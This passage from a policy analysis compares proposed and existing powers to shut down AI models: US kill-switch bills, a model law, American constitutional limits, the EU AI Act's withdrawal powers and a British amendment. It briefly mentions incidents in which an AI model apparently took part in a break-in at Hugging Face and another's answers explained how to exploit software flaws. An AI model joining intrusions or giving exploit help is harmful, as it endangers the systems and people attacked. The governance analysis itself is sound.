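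One obvious technical objection is that an attacker could take control of the shutdown mechanism and cut off hospitals, banks and power companies that rely on a model. Sastry and colleagues raised the same worry about off switches built into chips. The danger is smaller under this bill, because the company keeps the switch and the government gets no remote connection to it. Developers that host their own models can already turn them off, as Anthropic did in June.

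The bill would still add some risk. Companies would need controls that can act quickly on everything at once, and attackers could read the voluntary shutdown standards the agency would publish. A forged order might also work if staff have an hour or two to comply and no reliable way to check it. The bill has no procedure for authenticating orders. It could require confirmation through a second channel, and the company could require two employees to approve a full shutdown. The preserved weights would also need protection from theft.

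A genuine order can do some of the same damage. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that depend on a model staying available. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The June order would have harmed Anthropic's customers less if the company had been able to offer them an older model with the same functions.

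### The Center for AI Policy's model law

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act as model legislation, a draft that an outside group writes for legislators to borrow from. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* goes through it section by section. The act would create a new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems into four levels of concern. A developer of a high-concern system would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and the deployment.

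The emergency powers belong to the president, who could declare an emergency for up to a year over a national-security risk from AI, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop work on advanced AI, require safety measures, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take "any other actions" that the agency's head considered necessary against an imminent major security risk, as long as they were consistent with the rest of the statute. Officials could use that clause to justify seizing chips. Defying an emergency order would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

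A one-year expiry is too long to do much good. The order against Fable and Interior's drilling halt would both have ended before anyone had to justify the emergency again.

Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency and expects governments to abuse them, but supports this power anyway. He argues that a president facing an imminent threat from an AI system would act with or without a statute, and that acting under another name is worse. The June letter, two years later, supports his argument. The argument justifies an explicit power, but not a one-year term or an open-ended list of measures. He relies on periodic elections for democratic control.

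### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Much of Mowshowitz's criticism concerns the agency's discretion. The agency would score each permit application partly on the applicant's reputation and its "demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities". He warns that officials could use these criteria to refuse a company they disliked or to keep newcomers out. He acknowledges that without discretion, a company could satisfy every written rule while ignoring its purpose, but he still wants more fixed requirements and less scoring by points. The draft also leaves the agency to define the most dangerous category of systems later.

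Mowshowitz objected to the appeals for a different reason. Three officials, chosen at random from a pool that the agency appoints, would decide each application. A company that lost could go to an appeal board and then to the courts. He considers this backwards because criminal courts give defendants several chances to avoid convicting an innocent person, whereas the worst error here is to approve a dangerous model. His point is fair for new models' permits, but weaker once a model is in use, because wrongly stopping it then harms customers as well as the company.

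Some clauses would have weakened outside control of the agency. Congress can reject a federal rule, and an agency may not normally reissue one that is substantially the same. Under the draft, a new rule would count as different if a single material threshold or consequence changed by 20%. If Congress rejected a limit of 100 units, for example, the agency could issue a new rule with a limit of 80. Mowshowitz called this "shenanigans" and wanted the clause removed. Another clause would let a court weaken a stricter definition or scoring rule only with clear and convincing evidence that the agency had exceeded its authority or that weakening it posed no major security risk, and few companies could prove the absence of such a risk.

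Unlike the two House bills, the draft gives a second official inside the agency legal standing to challenge a head who is not cautious enough. That official could go to court if the head failed to order a stop. Jules Robins, another reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, praised the provision but worried that confidentiality rules might hinder the official.

The draft also set strict conflict-of-interest rules for senior officials. They could not own AI shares, could not have worked for a leading developer in the previous three years, and could not lobby for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz was concerned about the revolving door between regulators and industry but thought these limits might be too harsh.

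Other critics rejected the whole approach. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would block speech in advance. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which opposes heavy regulation of new technology, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had seen in his career.

### What the 2025 revision changed

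A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a revised draft, the Responsible AI Act. The new draft exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, as well as narrow systems with limited uses. In the 2024 version, monthly checks began at 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in the final training run, a threshold Mowshowitz considered too low. Independent auditors would now have to certify a developer's safeguards before the agency granted a deployment permit. This takes some discretion away from officials but raises the question of who chooses and pays the auditors.

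The revision keeps the emergency powers and adds compensation for "innocent parties". A hospital that loses a model it depends on would presumably qualify, as would a data-centre owner whose tenant caused the danger. It is less clear whether a developer would qualify if its model turned out to have been safe. If "innocent" means that the company broke no rule, Anthropic might have had a claim in June, but if it covers only bystanders, the company that loses most would get nothing. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) invites congressional offices to adopt all or part of the draft, and any office that uses the compensation clause should define "innocent".

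### The steel mills of 1952

The leading American case on emergency seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A district judge ruled against the government three weeks later, but the higher courts kept the seizure in force while they considered the case. On 2 June, 55 days after the order, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to take the mills.

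No statute authorised the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had declined to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes. Courts now usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

If enacted, either House bill would put an emergency order in Jackson's strongest category of presidential power, because Congress would have authorized it. A president who sent officials to remove chips from a data centre today, citing only the danger, would be much closer to Truman's position. That president's case would be weaker still if Congress had voted against a shutdown power. A bill's death in committee is weaker evidence of what Congress wants, because most bills die there.

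Truman had a slower option, because the Defense Production Act then allowed the government to requisition property under certain conditions. The government told the Court that this procedure was too cumbersome for the crisis. Officials enforcing an AI law may likewise avoid a lawful procedure that takes weeks when they believe they have hours, and drafters should account for that risk.

The Court could decide in 55 days partly because the main question was legal, so the justices did not have to determine whether a strike would really have left the army short of steel. A lawsuit over an AI order issued under a clear statute would mostly concern whether the model was dangerous, which takes longer to establish.

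### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Whether an AI company gets paid would depend heavily on what officials do with its property, as two cases from the Second World War illustrate.

In 1943 the government seized coal mines to end a strike and ran them for several months. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking and that the government had to pay for a loss its operation had caused. In 1942 the government had ordered gold mines to close because it wanted their miners and equipment for more useful work. The mine owners lost in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) because the government had never occupied or used the mines.

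Carrying away a company's chips, or running them for the government's own purposes, resembles the government's operation of the coal mines, while ordering the chips switched off resembles the order to the gold mines. A company could argue that a very long shutdown amounts to a taking, but courts weigh several factors and owners usually lose. Courts have also let governments destroy dangerous property without paying for it. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia ordered owners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease of apple trees, and the Supreme Court did not require the state to pay for the trees' value.

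Even a successful claim might cover little of a company's loss. Compensation for a temporary taking is usually the market rent. If officials take 10,000 chips for 30 days and the rent is $3 per chip per hour, the government would owe 10,000 × 720 hours × $3, or $21.6 million. It would not normally owe anything for customers who left during the seizure, and for a company with a popular model that loss could be many times larger.

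Weights are harder to value. If officials copy them, the company can still use its own copy. But the weights' value depends on secrecy, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. If the weights leaked from a government computer, the company would have a claim worth far more than the rent on its chips.

The constitutional rules therefore give officials a financial reason to order a shutdown instead of seizing hardware. A shutdown is usually the better choice anyway, because it is easier to reverse. But as a result, the Constitution will rarely require compensation for the orders officials are most likely to issue. If Congress wants the agency to pay for wrongful orders, it has to write that into the statute.

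### Is a shutdown order a restraint on speech?

Duffield's objection depends on how far the First Amendment protects AI models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect a model's answers as the speech of the person using it. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these questions.

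If the First Amendment applies, licensing is easier to defend than an outright ban on publication, which is almost always unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because it had not shown that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A federal judge did block a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the case became moot after another publication printed similar information. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for in a licensing scheme: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden of proof on the government.

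The Kill Switch Act does only moderately well against that list. It defines the incidents, though loosely, and requires the Secretary to decide within five days of a request. A company can go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court and does not assign the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act puts that burden on the Secretary at the hearing, but delays access to a court. The 2024 model law is the most open to legal challenge of the three. Its permits depend on the agency's judgment of an applicant's character, and Mark and Scher warn that a moratorium on development comes close to the kind of ban that courts nearly always reject.

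Much would also depend on what the model had done. An order over the Hugging Face break-in would target conduct, since the Constitution does not protect hacking by a person or a program. The order against Fable concerned answers that explained how to exploit software flaws, and those answers look more like speech. A court might treat a restriction on them as a rule about content and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored restriction. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test for biological weapons, because the Supreme Court has accepted preventing terrorism as a compelling interest without proof of an imminent attack. Switching off a whole model because some of its answers are dangerous would be hard to call narrow, unless the developer could not block only those answers.

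### Clear authority and slow rules

The major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court relied on in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher are certain that the doctrine applies to a licensing scheme for AI. They do not think the Defense Production Act gives that permission, because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep a product off the market. Both House bills grant the emergency power explicitly, so they would solve most of this problem.

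The agency would still be slow to write rules, though the AI Kill Switch Act requires the first ones within 90 days. A major federal rule can spend up to 90 days under White House review, at least 30 days open for public comment, and up to another 90 days in a final review. Those steps alone can take 210 days. The agency would also need time to write the rule, answer the comments and, if it wants to collect information from companies, get approval, which Mark and Scher estimate can take up to 208 days.

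Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from these steps, and they note that a deadline shorter than the normal review can have the same effect. An agency can also skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. But public comment is one of the few chances outsiders have to object before the Secretary redefines which companies the bill covers. Skipping it also makes the rule easier to challenge in court. A federal judge struck down the government's mask requirement for travellers during the Covid-19 pandemic partly because officials had not justified skipping comment. If a court did the same to a rule that extended the Kill Switch Act to smaller developers, an order against one of them would probably be invalid too.

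## The EU's power to withdraw a model and the British shutdown amendment

The European Commission already has the kind of power that Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can require a company to take a model off the EU market. In Britain, a Labour MP proposed in June 2026 letting a minister shut down AI systems and the data centres that run them.

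### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission acts through its AI Office. The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them for the first year, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | What must come first |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information about a model | A request that states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
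| Article 92 | Test the model, with access that can extend to its source code | Consultation of a board of member-state representatives, and either inadequate documents or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Article 93 | Require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | A finding that the measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Article 101 | Fine the company | Preliminary findings and a chance to answer them |

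A withdrawal stops further supply of a model, and a recall also covers copies that customers already have. These measures are formally requests under the EU's AI Act, but a company that refuses one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay at most €600 million, about what the AI Kill Switch Act would allow for a month of noncompliance. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 sets no daily penalty for these companies, and the Commission cannot switch a model off itself.

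Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the clause on withdrawal and recall, which are more drastic, has no such condition. The act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, lists withdrawal among the ways to enforce a company's duties, so a serious breach might be enough without proof of danger. EU law requires every measure to be proportionate, and the Commission would have to explain why a milder one would not work. But Article 93, unlike the FRONTIER Act, sets no minimum level of harm.

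### Training runs and unreleased models

Article 93 is the only binding provision in Perez's survey for stopping a general-purpose model, and it almost certainly does not let the Commission halt the training of a new one. It restricts "making available on the market", which Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines as commercial supply for distribution or use in the EU, paid or free. A company still training a model is not supplying it. The act also exempts research, testing and development before release.

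The Office can still learn about a large run, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in training. The act presumes systemic risk above that level. The Commission could also argue that reducing the risk from a model on sale requires the company to stop training that model further. That argument would not cover a new model that nobody outside the company has used.

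After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the Commission could now order GPT-5.6 Sol off the market, but Article 93 would probably not cover the unreleased model that took part.

The Commission does not appear to have ordered any model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the first four months. A case would normally start with documents and an evaluation, so this is not yet evidence of reluctance. Without such an order, nobody knows how the Commission or the courts will interpret "necessary and appropriate".

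### What the company is owed

*Article 94* gives AI companies the procedural rights in Article 18 of a 2019 regulation on product safety checks. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, notify the company of it without delay and explain how to challenge it. The company normally has at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

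Anthropic had far less protection against Commerce's letter in June than a company would have against a Commission order. However, the Commission would review its own order, and no judge or other institution has to approve it beforehand.

The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" with the company before the Commission requires anything. If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding in a formal decision. This can settle a problem without taking a product from its users. But if the company quietly withdraws a model during the talks, there is no decision for a court to review, as with the American request to OpenAI.

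Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security information, to request only what they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. Since most of the evidence will come from the company, secrecy will probably hurt the company less here than it hurt Banco Popular's investors. It will mainly affect customers and the public, who may not learn how the Office tested a model. But if a competitor or an employee provides a tip, the company may see only part of the case against it.

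### Getting an order suspended

A company can challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on their own view of what the company deserves. They can annul a withdrawal order only if it is unlawful, and they usually give the Commission some latitude on complex technical judgments. A company that obeys a withdrawal order and challenges it therefore gets a narrower review than one that defies the order and contests the fine.

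Suing does not suspend the order. The company has to ask the court's president for a suspension and satisfy three conditions:

- Its case must look reasonably arguable at first sight.
- It must be likely to suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment.
- Its interest in a suspension must outweigh the interests on the other side.

The second condition is the hardest for a large company to meet. EU judges generally treat lost revenue as reparable unless the loss threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its position in the market. A start-up with one model could meet that test, but Google almost certainly could not. Still, any developer could argue that customers who switch to a rival during a long ban will not come back.

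Three well-known cases against technology companies give a realistic idea of the timing, counted from the day each company sued.

| Company | What it had to do | Ruling on suspension | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (2004) | Share technical information with competitors and offer Windows without its media player | Refused after six and a half months | After 3 years and 3 months |
| Amazon (2023) | Publish an archive of its advertisements | Granted after 12 weeks, reversed six months later | After 2 years and 4 months |
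| ByteDance, TikTok's owner (2023) | Follow special rules for the largest platforms | Refused after 12 weeks | After 8 months, in an expedited case |

All three companies lost, Microsoft on everything except a minor point. The Amazon case is the most discouraging for an AI developer. The vice-president of the Court of Justice accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in applying the new law without years of delay. The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly when it refused Anthropic a stay. If judges will enforce a rule about an advertising archive despite likely irreparable harm to a company, they are unlikely to let lost sales outweigh a warning about a dangerous model.

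The president can act faster by suspending a decision provisionally, even before hearing the Commission, until there has been time to consider the request properly. This could bring a model back within days, but the president would need a strong reason to do it against a safety order. Without a provisional suspension, an eighteen-day order like the one against Fable would end more than two months before a typical ruling on suspension.

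A company that wins can claim damages from the EU, but it has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, not just an ordinary legal error. This undermines the courts' approach to suspension, because a judge may refuse to suspend an order on the ground that money can repair the harm, when the company may have no right to that money.

### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 employees in July 2026, according to The Next Web. The AI Office as a whole is larger, but this unit has to cover every leading developer and four kinds of systemic risk: biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. In May, five members of the European Parliament from several political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its tasks.

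A unit this small makes the Commission more likely to miss a model that should be stopped, partly because of how Article 93 works. The Commission cannot order a company to reduce a systemic risk until an evaluation has raised serious concern. If the unit is busy with one model, it may not evaluate another, and the Commission would then have no legal ground for such an order. It could still try to withdraw the second model, but it would have to defend its most drastic measure without the evidence an evaluation provides.

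The unit also depends on the companies for information. The Office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting access to some leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both problems arose before the Office could enforce anything. Companies can now be fined for refusing access or supplying misleading information, which should help, but the Office still cannot ask about a danger it has never heard of.

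Under the act, independent experts can carry out evaluations for the Office, and a scientific panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a company, as Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) sets out. The Commission can refuse the panel's request.

Nobody can easily force the Commission to act. A member state or the Parliament can sue it for failing to do something EU law requires, but Article 93 provides only that it "may" impose a measure. The European Ombudsman can investigate complaints of poor administration, but its findings are not binding. In an open letter in July, think tanks, members of the Parliament and dozens of AI experts urged the Office to use its powers as soon as concerns arise. Almost any order would target an American or Chinese company, so the Commission will also have diplomatic reasons to wait.

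### New clause 12

The British proposal was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to large data centres. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, tabled it as new clause 12 with supporters from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru. The text is in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026).

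The clause would not have created the power directly. It would have allowed ministers to make regulations letting the Secretary of State, the responsible cabinet minister, order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system it runs. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer system.
- An AI system run from a data centre had caused or contributed to this.
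- The result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The AI system also had to be available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model that escaped during a test would not have met this condition. The minister could have stopped a training run by closing the building it was in, but only in response to an emergency that a system already in use had helped cause.

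No judge or other official would have had to agree before the minister acted. The minister would have had to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. Data-centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, hold regular exercises and keep a secure line to the minister, which would have reduced the danger of forged orders. The AI Kill Switch Act does not address that danger. Before reopening, an operator would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another.

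Sobel told the Commons that any operator who received a shutdown direction would have an immediate right to go to the High Court. The amendment's text instead attached the right to apply to the court, along with written notice and reasons, to a separate set of enforcement powers. Officials could use these powers, which included closing premises and turning systems off, if they believed an operator was breaking the rules on equipment, communications and exercises. The court could then confirm, vary or cancel the requirements officials had imposed, add new ones, or order compensation.

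For the shutdown direction, the clause guaranteed only the report to Parliament. The operator could still have sought ordinary judicial review, but that rarely leads to damages. Ministers could have added a better appeal in the regulations. The omission was probably a drafting mistake, since it contradicts what Sobel said the clause would do, but it would have left the clause's most serious order without the protection. The compensation provision also didn't specify who could claim or what counted as a loss.

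### What the government chose instead

MPs debated the clause on 16 June, four days after the American order against Fable. Sobel said he would not push it to a vote, so the Commons never decided on it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that the bill already let the government give directions to regulated organisations when a compromised computer system, or the threat of one, endangered national security. Such a direction could, for example, make an organisation stop using an AI model and isolate it, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. Narayan agreed to meet Sobel to discuss it further.

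The government later proposed amendments in the House of Lords to widen these powers. The amendments, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let ministers order a business that provides something essential to stop using a particular supplier's product. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate, give reasons, and consult both the business and the supplier. But the minister could, on national-security grounds, skip the reasons and the consultation, and could forbid the business to reveal that the order exists. A published summary and a yearly count for Parliament would provide some outside scrutiny, but the minister could leave sensitive details out of the summary.

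Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an appeal on the merits to the Upper Tribunal, a senior court, for anyone found to have broken a direction. The tribunal would reach its own view instead of checking only whether the minister had acted lawfully. It could hear secret evidence in the company's absence, with someone appointed to represent the company's interests. This is a better appeal than most American companies get against a security order, but a business would have to break the direction before it could appeal. An AI developer whose customers obeyed would have no appeal under the amendment.

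Clement-Jones also revived the shutdown power in September, calling it a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The following month the government tabled its own clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause was meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details to follow in regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and penalise those that refuse. Smith objected that the government had introduced these powers so late that Parliament would have about a day to examine them. By these accounts, the government acted on Sobel's concern about AI incidents but did not adopt the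 power to shut down data centres.

### Market access and machines

The Commission's power covers developers that supply the EU market, including one in California that serves French hospitals from computers in Virginia. The British clause would have covered data centres in the UK, so it could have closed one outside London whoever owned the model, but it could not have shut down the computers in Virginia.

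An order about market access is easier to confine to one territory. Companies already release models in some countries and not others. Research cited by Smith found that they had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States. A company could therefore obey the Commission and keep serving everyone else, whereas Anthropic had to switch Fable off worldwide. But the model would keep running elsewhere, and an agent on a server outside the EU could still attack computers inside it. Article 93 also depends on the developer being willing and able to obey. Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall every copy.

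An order to a data centre works even if the developer has lost control of the model or refuses to cooperate. It can also cut off many customers who have nothing to do with the danger, since a hospital or tax office may rent space in the same building as an AI company. Amazon and Microsoft together have 70% to 80% of the British public cloud market, according to competition-authority figures quoted in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Sobel's clause would have let the minister stop a single AI system instead of a whole data centre, but only an operator that can isolate one tenant's machines could carry out such an order.

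The two powers also differ in who is left to challenge a mistaken order. The Commission's order goes to the developer, which knows the model and has the most to lose, whereas a shutdown order goes to the operator of the data centre, which may know little about the model and lose only some rent. If Parliament returns to Sobel's idea, it should give the developer and the other tenants, as well as the operator, notice and a right to go to court.
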